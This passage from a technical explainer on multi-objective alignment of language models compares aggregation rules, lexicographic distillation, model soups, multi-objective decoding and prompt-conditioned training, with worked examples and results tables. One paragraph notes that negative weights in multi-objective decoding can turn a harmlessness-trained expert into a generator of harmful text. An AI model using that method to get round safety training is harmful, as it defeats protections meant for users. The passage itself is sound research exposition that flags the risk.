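Other rules drop the constant exchange rate, but each requires a different decision. The table applies these rules to A, B and C without a KL penalty, with equal weights wherever a rule uses them.

| Rule | Best single response | Best mixture on average | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A or B | Any mixture of A and B | An exchange rate |
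| Chebyshev | C | Half A, half B | Weights and an ideal score for each objective |
| Worst objective | C | Half A, half B | A common scale |
| Most helpful, with harmlessness of at least 0.4 | C | 60% A, 40% B | What to maximise and where to set the minimum |
| Harmlessness first, then helpfulness | B | B | An order, and when two scores count as equal |

The middle columns differ because most of these rules are not linear. As *gTLO* (2022) explains, scoring the average outcome with a non-linear rule gives a different result from averaging the scores. A and B each score 0 on their worst objective, so an even mixture gets 0 if the developer scores each response and then averages, but 0.5 if the developer averages first. Ordinary RLHF turns each response into one number before averaging, so a developer who puts a non-linear rule into the reward model is optimizing the value in the first column.

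Chebyshev scoring, which the literature often spells Tchebycheff, looks at how far a response falls short of the best achievable score r* on each objective. It picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise the largest of w₁(r₁* − r₁), …, w_K(r_K* − r_K)

A has no shortfall on helpfulness and a shortfall of 1 on harmlessness. B has the reverse, and C has a shortfall of 0.6 on both. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B and 0.3 for C, so C is chosen because its value is the smallest. C is still chosen when the weight on helpfulness is anywhere between 0.375 and 0.625.

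Applied to averages, the Chebyshev rule gives the fine control that the weighted sum lacks. A helpfulness weight of 0.7 produces 70% A and 30% B, whereas the same weight in a penalised weighted sum gave 94% A. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the positive weights in the Chebyshev rule reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that always make the same choice. However, some of the rule's solutions may still be improvable on one objective without worsening the others, which cannot happen with a weighted sum whose weights are all positive.

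The rule is awkward to train on because only the largest shortfall counts, so the training signal changes abruptly when a different objective takes over. A smooth version gives the other shortfalls a little weight too. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) trained language models with the smooth version and found it more stable and more effective than the original. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as an input, the smooth version worked better than weighted sums on non-convex Pareto fronts but still struggled when those fronts were also disconnected.

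A related option, the weighted geometric mean, raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses it to rank lists of recommendations, because a high score on one objective can't fully make up for a very low score on another. With this method, A and B would both get 0 and C would get 0.4. The result depends on where zero is, which doesn't matter in a weighted sum, so the method also needed a small minimum score to keep one failure from cancelling the other scores.

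*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising the worst objective is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum whose weights come from the optimisation instead of being set in advance. In the example these weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If a different reward model halved every harmlessness score, the best mixture would become one-third A and two-thirds B, and the weights would become one-third and two-thirds, although nobody's priorities had changed. If one objective's scores were always the lowest, the rule would ignore all the others. *MPO* (2025) therefore considers normalisation particularly important for this rule.

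### Constraints

A developer can instead maximise one objective while requiring a minimum level of another. It may be easier to say that harmlessness must average at least 0.4 than to say how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. The usual way to train for this is to maximise

r_helpful + λ(r_harmless − 0.4)

and adjust λ, called the multiplier, along the way. The algorithm raises λ when average harmlessness is below 0.4 and lowers it when there is room to spare. Since a λ of 3 has the same effect as weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the multiplier is an objective weight that training sets.

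In the example, if λ is below 1, the best response is A, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, the best response is B, which is far more harmless than the constraint requires. The multiplier therefore settles at 1, where every mixture of A and B has the same total, and the constraint determines which mixture is used, here 60% A. Any harmlessness minimum between 0 and 1 would give the same multiplier, so the final weights, 0.5 and 0.5, don't show whether the safety requirement was strict or lenient.

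A constraint on the average also allows individual failures. In this mixture, 60% of people get a response that scores 0 on harmlessness. Requiring every response to score at least 0.4 would rule out A and leave C as the most helpful option, but this works only if the reward model is reliable on each response.

Applying a threshold one step at a time can also go wrong. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small decision problem in which an agent tries to save time once its first objective has reached a required level. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent settles on a plan that another available plan Pareto-dominates on average.

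### Strict priority

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives and uses each lower-ranked one only to break ties on those above it, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. *SPA* (2025) applies this rule to language models. It makes the model as harmless as possible, then as helpful as possible without any loss of harmlessness.

A lexicographic rule that ranks responses by harmlessness first, and by helpfulness only to break ties, can't always be expressed as a single score. Suppose harmlessness x and helpfulness y can each take any value from 0 to 1, and some score u(x, y) ranks every response by this rule. For each x, u(x, 1) must be greater than u(x, 0), which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because every response with a higher x must score higher than every response with a lower one. Each gap contains at least one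 fraction, so every value of x would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

When there are finitely many possible scores, a weighted sum can give one objective strict priority over another if the first has a large enough weight. If harmlessness x and helpfulness y are both rated in whole numbers from 0 to 4, the total 5x + y works, because one more point of harmlessness adds 5 and a drop in helpfulness subtracts at most 4. In general, the ratio of the first weight to the second must exceed the range of the second objective divided by the smallest gap between scores in the first. If scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the ratio must exceed 100, and with finer steps the second objective soon has almost no influence on training.

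This trick ranks single responses correctly, but training changes many responses at once. Suppose an update lowers harmlessness by one point in one response out of ten and raises helpfulness by one point in the other nine. Summed over the ten responses, 5x + y goes up by 4, so training would favour the update, whereas a rule that puts average harmlessness strictly first would reject it.

The other difficulty is that two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so a literal lexicographic rule would almost never reach the second objective. Any usable version needs someone to decide when the first objective is good enough.

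### Lexicographic on-policy distillation

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) builds strict priority among objectives into the choice of teacher instead of the reward. The method, LMOPD, starts with expert models trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model at the AI company Cohere. A student model, which starts as a copy of that model, writes eight responses to each mathematics problem and learns to imitate an expert's word-by-word probabilities on those responses.

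LMOPD checks each response in order of priority, first for correctness, then for reasoning quality (which another language model judges), and then for conciseness. The expert for the first objective the response fails supervises the whole response. If the response passes every check, the student gets no correction. A wrong answer fails outright. For scores without a natural pass mark, such as conciseness, a response fails if it scores below the average of its group of eight, so the standard moves with the student.

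LMOPD's second step deals with conflicts between experts. At each word, it compares the change the chosen expert would make to the probabilities with the changes higher-priority experts would make, and removes any part of the chosen expert's change that opposes the others. A conciseness expert can then shorten a correct solution but is less able to undo what the model learned from the correctness expert.

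The researchers tested the models on three sets of competition problems, with 50 attempts at each problem. They used one expert for correctness and reasoning and another for conciseness, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, weight of 25 on correctness | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
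| Rewards paid only for correct answers | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Parameter averaging, 2:1 towards correctness | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| LMOPD | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

GDPO with equal weights cut the average response from 16,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6,200, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The sum of the three raw scores fell from 2.21 for the starting model to 2.08, so equal weights did not produce an equal trade. GDPO divides each reward by its spread, and the conciseness score can't fall much below two-thirds however long the response is, so normalisation probably made modest savings in length count as much as getting the answer right. The comparison also puts GDPO at some disadvantage, because Jang and colleagues trained it on raw conciseness, while their own conciseness expert earned nothing for a short wrong answer.

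LMOPD had the best accuracy and reasoning quality of the combined models, but the expert for correctness and reasoning scored 0.744, 0.770 and 0.796 by itself. The LMOPD student matched that expert and gained only 0.002 in conciseness from the second one, and learning so little about the lower priorities makes the top ones easier to protect.

A harder test used four experts and five objectives: correctness, sound reasoning, checking the answer, efficient reasoning and conciseness. LMOPD reached 0.748 accuracy, against 0.734 for the next best combined model, and kept about 90% of the improvement the best expert had made over the starting model. Without the step that removes conflicts, it kept only 54%. When the researchers assigned experts at random, accuracy fell below the starting model's. But LMOPD's scores for checking and efficiency fell slightly from where they started, and the sound-reasoning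 expert alone did better than LMOPD on the two highest priorities.

These results cover one company's model on mathematics, mostly with a single training run per method. Three runs of the two-expert version gave accuracies from 0.741 to 0.751, so its lead of about 0.01 over parameter averaging is small but probably not luck. The researchers warn that strict priority can leave later experts with few responses to teach from, because an expert teaches only on responses that have passed every earlier check. Each added objective therefore makes the choice of pass marks for the objectives above it more important.

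## Training one model per objective and blending them

Training on a weighted sum of rewards produces one model with one balance between the objectives. The most direct way to offer users a choice is to train a separate model for each balance, an approach known as multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). For each set of weights, the developer runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards, with the usual KL penalty. Users then choose among the finished models.

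MORLHF trains a separate model for each set of objective weights, which soon takes too much compute. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 training runs, three need 66 and five need 1,001. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but may skip the balance someone wants, because a small change in the weights can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Researchers therefore use MORLHF mostly as a baseline for judging methods that need less compute.

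### Replacing reinforcement learning with comparisons

One way to save compute is to use less of it in each training run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to several objectives. This method, MODPO, trains the language model directly on recorded comparisons, as DPO does.

Take helpfulness and harmlessness, with objective weights w and 1 − w. The developer has comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful of two responses, and a separately trained reward model for harmlessness. For the policy that is optimal for the weighted sum,

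w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected response's values from the chosen response's. Writing Δ for that difference and solving for helpfulness gives

Δr_help = (β/w) · Δlog(π/π_ref) − ((1 − w)/w) · Δr_harm

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of the recorded choice is σ(Δr_help), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). MODPO makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

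−E[log σ((β/w) · Δlog(π/π_ref) − ((1 − w)/w) · Δr_harm)]

The term with π is the reward that the language model implies, as in DPO. The term with r_harm, which Zhou and colleagues call the margin, removes the part of that reward due to harmlessness. Dividing by w puts the remainder on the scale of the helpfulness comparisons. With more than two objectives, the margin contains the weighted sum of the rewards for all the other objectives. When w = 1, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

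Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 point on helpfulness, so raters choose it about 73% of the time, but trails by 1 point on harmlessness. At w = 0.5 the differences cancel, and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. This policy minimizes the loss because the first term is 0, subtracting the margin of −1 gives 1, and σ(1) is about 73%, which matches the raters' choices. At w = 0.7 the combined lead is 0.4, and with β = 1 the policy multiplies the odds of the more helpful response by about 1.5. The loss is undefined at w = 0, and both terms become very large near it, so a developer who cares almost entirely about harmlessness would do better to swap the roles of the two objectives.

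In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum. On a safety task, Zhou and colleagues trained one model in 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. On long-form question answering, MODPO took 9.4 hours and MORLHF took 34.0. In a version of the safety task where two existing reward models stood in for human raters, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can learn to refuse without much trial and error. Automatic evaluators judged all the results. Even with MODPO, the developer still needs a separate training run for every set of objective weights.

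### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the number of runs to one per objective. Their method has three phases. In the training phase, the developer takes one pre-trained model and fine-tunes a copy on each reward, which produces K expert models with parameters θ₁, …, θ_K. In the selection phase, the developer averages the experts' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K

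The blending coefficients λ are non-negative and add up to one. A 70:30 blend of a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert averages every parameter with those weights, so a parameter that is 0.20 in the first and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.17. The developer tries several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keeps the one that gives the user the highest reward. If the user has already stated objective weights, the developer can use those as the coefficients. The blended model then answers new prompts like any other model.

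It's surprising that this works, because neural networks are non-linear and parameters halfway between two good models could easily produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity, which they extend from supervised learning to several rewards. If R_k(θ) is a model's average score on objective k, then for every objective and every set of coefficients

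R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_K R_k(θ_K)

Suppose the helpfulness expert averages 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness expert averages 0.3 and 0.8. Under the hypothesis, an even blend should score at least 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. A developer could get those same averages by tossing a coin to choose which expert answers each prompt, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that averaging parameters is at least as good as switching between experts at random.

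The other, stronger hypothesis is that the blends together form the Pareto front. A blend could beat random switching and still be worse than another model on every objective. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues define it relative to what the same training procedure can reach, and they test the hypothesis by comparing the blends with MORLHF.

Rame and colleagues attribute both properties to the shared starting point. Fine-tuning changes a pre-trained model's parameters only a little. Over short distances, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to its parameters, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the predictions. Linear mode connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch. They proved that both hypotheses hold approximately for a simple class of quadratic rewards, but acknowledge that a full theory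 is missing.

Their Lemma 1 states that if the blends form the Pareto front, and the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training, then some blend is optimal for that user. The lemma guarantees only that suitable blending coefficients exist, and they may differ from the user's objective weights. The weighted-sum assumption is also restrictive, since it excludes anyone who wants every answer to meet a minimum standard of harmlessness.

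The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that is small by current standards. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues compared the trade-offs by hypervolume, measured here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Rewarded soups scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for MORLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186. The soups, which came from only two training runs, were therefore about 8% worse on news and about 1% better on Reddit.

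The methods tied on image captions, and soups did better on image generation. In one image experiment, mixing 10% or 20% of a second expert into the first raised the first expert's score on its own objective. The evidence on chatbots was weaker because the reward models for the assistant task all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Their objectives conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness can.

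### Blending preferences that conflict

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried parameter averaging on preferences that contradict each other. They used three pairs of options: an answer could suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. They trained one expert model for each of the six options, using comparisons from GPT-4. A user picks one option from each pair, which allows eight combinations, and the researchers blended the three matching experts.

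They compared the blends with several alternatives, including a single model trained on all eight combinations with the preferences written into the prompt. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged pairs of responses to 50 prompts under each combination. The table gives win rates, excluding ties.

| Judge | Blended experts, average against all methods | Single prompted model, average against all methods | Blended experts against the prompted model |
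|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

The GPT-4 and human judges disagree about which method is best. GPT-4 also supplied the training comparisons, so the human result is better evidence of what users would prefer. The researchers used the same 50 prompts to decide which version of each trained model to keep, which probably inflates the trained models' results relative to simple prompting.

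Blending makes it much easier to add preferences. With ten pairs of preferences instead of three, 20 experts would cover 1,024 combinations. When Jang, Kim and colleagues added a sassy style and a sarcastic one, they trained two more experts and left the others unchanged, but had to retrain the prompted model on 16 combinations. GPT-4 then judged the blends better in 59.1% of comparisons, excluding ties. The prompted model may not need to train on every combination, though, since a model that has learned "concise" and "sarcastic" separately might be able to combine them.

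The personalised models also scored worse on general helpfulness. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful, ignoring the user's stated preferences, an ordinary RLHF model beat all of them.

### When the experts drift apart

Later work has found more problems with parameter averaging than the 2023 results suggested. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which a model has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

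r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The expert for r₁ is at (1, 1) and the expert for r₂ is at (3, −1). Averaging their parameters equally gives a blend at (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5, an average of −3.5. The best model for equal objective weights is at (2, −0.6), with an average of −2.6. A model at (1.6, −0.26) beats the blend on both rewards, with about −1.95 and −4.15. The blend falls short because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, and plain averaging doesn't adjust for this.

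Linear mode connectivity holds in this example. The experts average −4 on r₁ and −10 on r₂, and the blend scores higher on both. But the blends do not form the Pareto front, so a blend scoring above the straight line between two experts does not show that it is close to optimal. Rame and colleagues' guarantee covers quadratic rewards like these, but it only limits how far a blend can fall short.

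Bone Soup, proposed by Xie's group, trains each "backbone" model on a mixture of the rewards, with most of the weight on one objective and the rest split among the others. In the example, backbones trained on 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint, (2, −0.58), is almost exactly the optimum.

The blending coefficients then have to account for the reward mixtures used to train the backbones. If B is the matrix of those mixtures and w is the user's objective weights, the coefficients are λ = B⁻¹w. With two backbones trained at 70:30 and 30:70, a user who wants 70:30 gets the first backbone unchanged, and a user who wants 50:50 gets an even blend. A user who wants 90:10 gets coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. That blend extrapolates beyond the two backbones, and linear mode connectivity gives no assurance there. More specialised backbones reduce the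 extrapolation but bring back the original problem, so Xie's group tried main weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps and kept the best.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general negative result. Under the KL penalty and most of its alternatives, no average of the experts' parameters is optimal for some networks and rewards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the theorem, which shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

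Shi and colleagues illustrate why averaging parameters can fail with attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. These layers multiply two tables of parameters together, so reversing the sign of both tables leaves the output unchanged. A model with the original tables and one with the reversed tables behave identically, but averaging their tables gives only zeros. Experts that start from the same model are unlikely to differ in this way, but the example shows that two networks can behave alike and still have parameters that can't be usefully averaged. If the experts differ only in a linear last layer, however, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging the scores they give each possible next word.

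Training experts for longer, or on very different tasks, probably makes a poor blend more likely. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the experts differ greatly, the blend can be poor on every objective. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B experts trained on one objective each drifted out of the region where all the objectives score well, and blending them produced sharp trade-offs. Models meant to think before some answers and respond directly to others lost the distinction. Training each expert on a mixture that favoured its own objective kept the blends close to the specialists, which supports the idea behind Bone Soup. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the fix works as well after reinforcement learning.

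Researchers still use parameter averaging as a baseline for newer methods. Jang, Campos and Qi compared it with LMOPD, using experts trained from a model with roughly 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

Blending is also more complicated with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and that both *Rewarded soups* and *Personalized Soups* used. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns an update to them as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging two experts' updates gives a different result from averaging their B and A matrices separately and then multiplying. For example, treat each matrix as a single number. If one expert has B = 2 and A = 3 and the other has B = 4 and A = 1, their updates are 6 and 4, which average 5.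 Averaging B and A first gives 3 × 2 = 6. Only averaging the updates matches the parameter averaging that *Rewarded soups* describes. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) adds that standard merging methods transfer poorly to LoRA, and it cites earlier work in which models with LoRA updates lined up less well with one another than fully fine-tuned models did.

### Combining predictions instead of parameters

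Shi and colleagues avoid averaging parameters altogether. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions while they write. It follows from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. An expert trained to the optimum on reward rᵢ satisfies

πᵢ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x)

Raise each expert's probability to the power of its objective weight and multiply the results. The reference probability then appears with the exponent w₁ + … + w_K, which is 1, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

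π₁^w₁ × … × π_K^w_K ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/β)

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum. The policy that MORLHF aims for with these objective weights is therefore

π_w(y | x) = π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^w_K / Z(x)

A developer with optimal experts can build it without further training, and without access to the reward models.

The three responses about sleeping tablets again score (1, 0) for the schedule (A), (0, 1) for the warning (B) and (0.4, 0.4) for the general advice (C). If the reference model gives each of them equally often and β is 0.5, the helpfulness expert gives A 70% of the time, B 9% and C 21%. The harmlessness expert gives A 9% of the time, B 70% and C 21%. With equal objective weights, the formula gives A and B about 35% each and C 29%. Choosing an expert at random would give C only 21% of the time. Multiplying the experts' probabilities favours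 responses that both are fairly likely to give, because a low probability from either one lowers the product.

The derivation assumes that every expert was trained with the same reference model and the same β. If the developer trained the helpfulness expert with β = 0.05 and the harmlessness expert with β = 0.1, equal exponents would give helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness. A user who asked for an even balance could not tell this from the stated objective weights.

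### Whole responses and single words

The formula is exact for whole responses, but using it directly requires computing Z(x), the sum of the products over every possible response. That is impossible, so MOD works one token at a time. At each step it runs all the experts on the prompt and the text so far. For each candidate token, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that objective's weight and multiplies the results, then picks the token with the highest product. In practice, it does this by taking a weighted sum of the experts' log-probabilities for each token.

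Combining the experts' probabilities token by token can give the wrong answer because the experts may agree on the next token and disagree about what comes after it. Suppose both experts give two possible openings a 50% chance each. After a cautious opening, both are certain to continue in the same way. After the other opening, one expert gives 90% to a schedule and 10% to a referral, and the other does the reverse. With equal objective weights, the formula for whole responses gives the cautious opening 62.5%, because the experts agree on what follows. The token-by-token method gives it only 50%, because the probabilities for the first token don't reflect the later disagreement. Always picking the most likely token adds another error, because the best first token doesn't always lead to the best response. Shi and colleagues list the loss from working token by token among the method's limitations.

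Imperfect experts are another source of error. Shi and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is at most 2e^C · L, where L is the largest gap between an expert's log-probability for any response and the ideal one, and C limits how far the experts have moved from the reference model. The bound is weaker for long answers because gaps in log-probability can add up over a response. An error of 0.02 per token could reach 10 after 500 tokens.

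In tests with Llama 2 7B, MOD scored higher than parameter averaging on reward models for each pair drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, its total reward was 12.8% higher. MOD did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness with humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task.

Xie's group compared MOD with both kinds of parameter blend, also using Llama 2 7B. In their table, a higher hypervolume is better, the opposite of the convention in *Rewarded soups*.

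| Objectives | Rewarded soups | MOD | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful summaries and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Here MOD and rewarded soups score nearly the same, although Shi's group found MOD clearly better on much the same task. Each group found its own method best, and both used reward models for these comparisons, so it is unclear whether MOD or soups is better. Bone Soup's lead is larger, but some of it may come from an extra step that moves the finished blend further from the model training started from. On the summaries, a conditioned model scored 1.23, higher than all three, but offered fewer distinct trade-offs.

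### Surprises from MOD

Since MOD combines only the experts' predictions, the experts can have different sizes as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. The combination also did better on mathematics, general reasoning and avoiding toxic text.

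With roughly equal weights, the combination scored higher on general reasoning than any of the three models, but its coding score fell to 22.0, below the weakest model's 26.2. A combination can therefore be worse at a task than every expert in it, which linear mode connectivity would rule out for a parameter blend. This result is consistent with the theory, which concerns the rewards the experts were trained on, because none of these models was trained on the benchmark scores.

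MOD also accepts negative objective weights. Starting from the helpfulness expert, Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness expert increasingly negative weights, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9 while the answers stayed fluent. With the same coefficients, parameter averaging produced a single repeated word, because the blend had moved far beyond the region between the experts. Anyone who can run the separate experts can therefore use a model trained to be harmless to produce harmful text, so a developer who offers this control would need to restrict the range of weights.

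### Training, storage and running costs

The methods move the expense to different stages.

| Method | Training runs | Models to store | Models to run for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per set of objective weights | One per set of objective weights | One |
| MODPO | The same number, each about 3.5 times cheaper | One per set of objective weights | One |
| Rewarded soups | One per objective | One per objective | One |
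| Bone Soup | One per objective, plus short trials | One per objective | One |
| MOD | One per objective | One per objective | One per objective |

Lee and colleagues measured 18.5 GPU hours of training for rewarded soups with two objectives and at least 18.8 for Bone Soup, in a comparison where MORLHF needed eleven runs. The saving in compute grows with the number of trade-offs offered, since the same experts can be blended to produce any number of them.

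A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes about 14 gigabytes. With three objectives, MOD needs about 42 gigabytes of memory and three times the computation of a single model for every token. Shi and colleagues recommend using LoRA, which reduces the memory because the experts share one base model and differ only in small updates. Each expert still has to compute its predictions separately.

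Rewarded soups is better suited to a few popular settings, because when everyone wants the same blend, it takes no more compute to run than a single model. A service with 1,000 simultaneous users who each want a different balance would need 1,000 sets of blended parameters, or at least 1,000 blended updates, and could no longer process their requests together as efficiently. MOD is better suited to this case because it uses the objective weights only when it combines the predictions, so the same three experts can serve every user.

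In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They argue that changing parameters controls the text too indirectly, because a long chain of computation lies between the two, and that MOD depends too heavily on the quality of its experts and uses too much memory. Their method first uses Bone Soup to make a base model that matches the user's objective weights. It then steers that model's choice of tokens with a value model, which estimates how well a partly written response is likely to score on an objective. Instead of running one value model per objective, they blend the value models' parameters into one, and they found in tests that linear mode connectivity holds for these models too. The computation per token no longer grows with the number of objectives, but the method again depends on parameters that can be averaged.

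## Training a single model to follow stated weights

Parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding start from experts, each trained for one objective or a fixed mixture, and combine them with a formula to reach the balances in between. A conditioned model instead takes the user's choice as an input. It receives many different choices during training, so it is trained on intermediate balances such as 60:40 as well as the extremes, and the developer needs only one training run. Conditioning methods differ in whether the user states target scores, a direction or objective weights, and in whether that statement goes into the prompt or changes the model's parameters.

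### Target scores in the prompt

NVIDIA introduced SteerLM in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning, and collected the HelpSteer ratings for use with it. A rating model trained on such data labels a large set of existing responses with scores, such as 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. The developer then fine-tunes a language model to reproduce each response y, given the prompt x and the response's scores a:

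maximise E[log π(y | x, a)]

The finished model accepts any list of scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses a SteerLM-style model as a baseline, puts the scores in a line before the question. The line begins with "Attributes:" and gives a level for each attribute. In the HelpSteer experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in this way on labelled responses from Open Assistant.

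This training never checks whether the model's own responses earn the scores in the prompt. *HelpSteer2* points out the gap and describes a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, which aims at the distribution that Bayes's rule gives:

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)

The last term is the chance that response y gets scores a, which the rating model can estimate. The original SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and further training moves its probabilities towards those given by the formula. Another risk is that the model drifts far from the supervised model it started from. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found this when it reimplemented SteerLM for dialogue, with some changes. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, became very large.

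Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), use the same idea with scores from reward models. RiC writes the rewards a response received into its prompt and fine-tunes one model on the result. They report that it needed about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues later measured about 20%, compared with eleven reinforcement learning runs. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that RiC's trade-offs spread out early in training and then stopped improving, possibly because supervised learning only imitates the responses it is given.

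Target scores suit attributes like verbosity, where someone wants a certain level rather than as much as possible, but they are awkward for expressing priorities. A developer can't interpret a harmlessness target of 2 without knowing whether the reward model's scores run from −3 to 3 or from 0 to 100, so converting a user's 70:30 balance into target scores requires each reward's range. The simplest conversion sets each target a fraction w of the way from the lowest score to the highest, where w is the attribute's weight. Yang's group derived a more careful conversion from an idealised optimisation problem, but as Lee and colleagues note, it still requires the ranges.

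Even with the ranges, a target may be unattainable. The three responses about sleeping tablets scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The simple conversion turns equal weights into a target of (0.5, 0.5), which none of them reaches, and a user who requests (1, 1) sets a target even further from all three. The rating model should then give every response a probability near zero of earning the target scores, so which responses SteerLM 2.0's formula favours depends mostly on the rating model's errors. A target can also be too low. If a response scoring (0.6, 0.6) existed, a model that followed the (0.5, 0.5) target exactly would give the user something worse. The attainable scores also vary with the prompt, since a response to a request for a pancake recipe can get full marks on both objectives.

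### A direction in reward space

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), from 2024, avoids this problem by specifying a direction without a distance. The direction represents the user's preference in a space with one axis per reward, and DPA writes its coordinates into the prompt. For each training prompt, the developer samples several responses and scores each by how far it lies in that direction, which amounts to a sum of its rewards weighted by the coordinates. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the best responses. Gupta and colleagues group DPA with RiC because both alternate rounds of fine-tuning with this kind of selection, called rejection sampling.

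Any set of sampled responses has one that lies furthest in the requested direction in reward space, so the request can always be met. In principle, the direction can also favour less of something, such as fewer words. But its effect depends on the scales of the rewards, as with any weighted sum. The fine-tuning also uses only the winning responses, so the model gets no information about how bad the others were.

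### Objective weights in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google, put objective weights in the prompt and train on comparisons. Their method is multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). Each training step begins by drawing a random set of weights, rounded to one decimal place, and writing them before the user's question, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model writes two responses. Reward models score both on every objective without seeing the weights, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one. The model then takes a step on the ordinary DPO loss:

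−log σ(β · log[π(y₊ | x′)/π_ref(y₊ | x′)] − β · log[π(y₋ | x′)/π_ref(y₋ | x′)])

where x′ is the question with its weights attached, y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other one.

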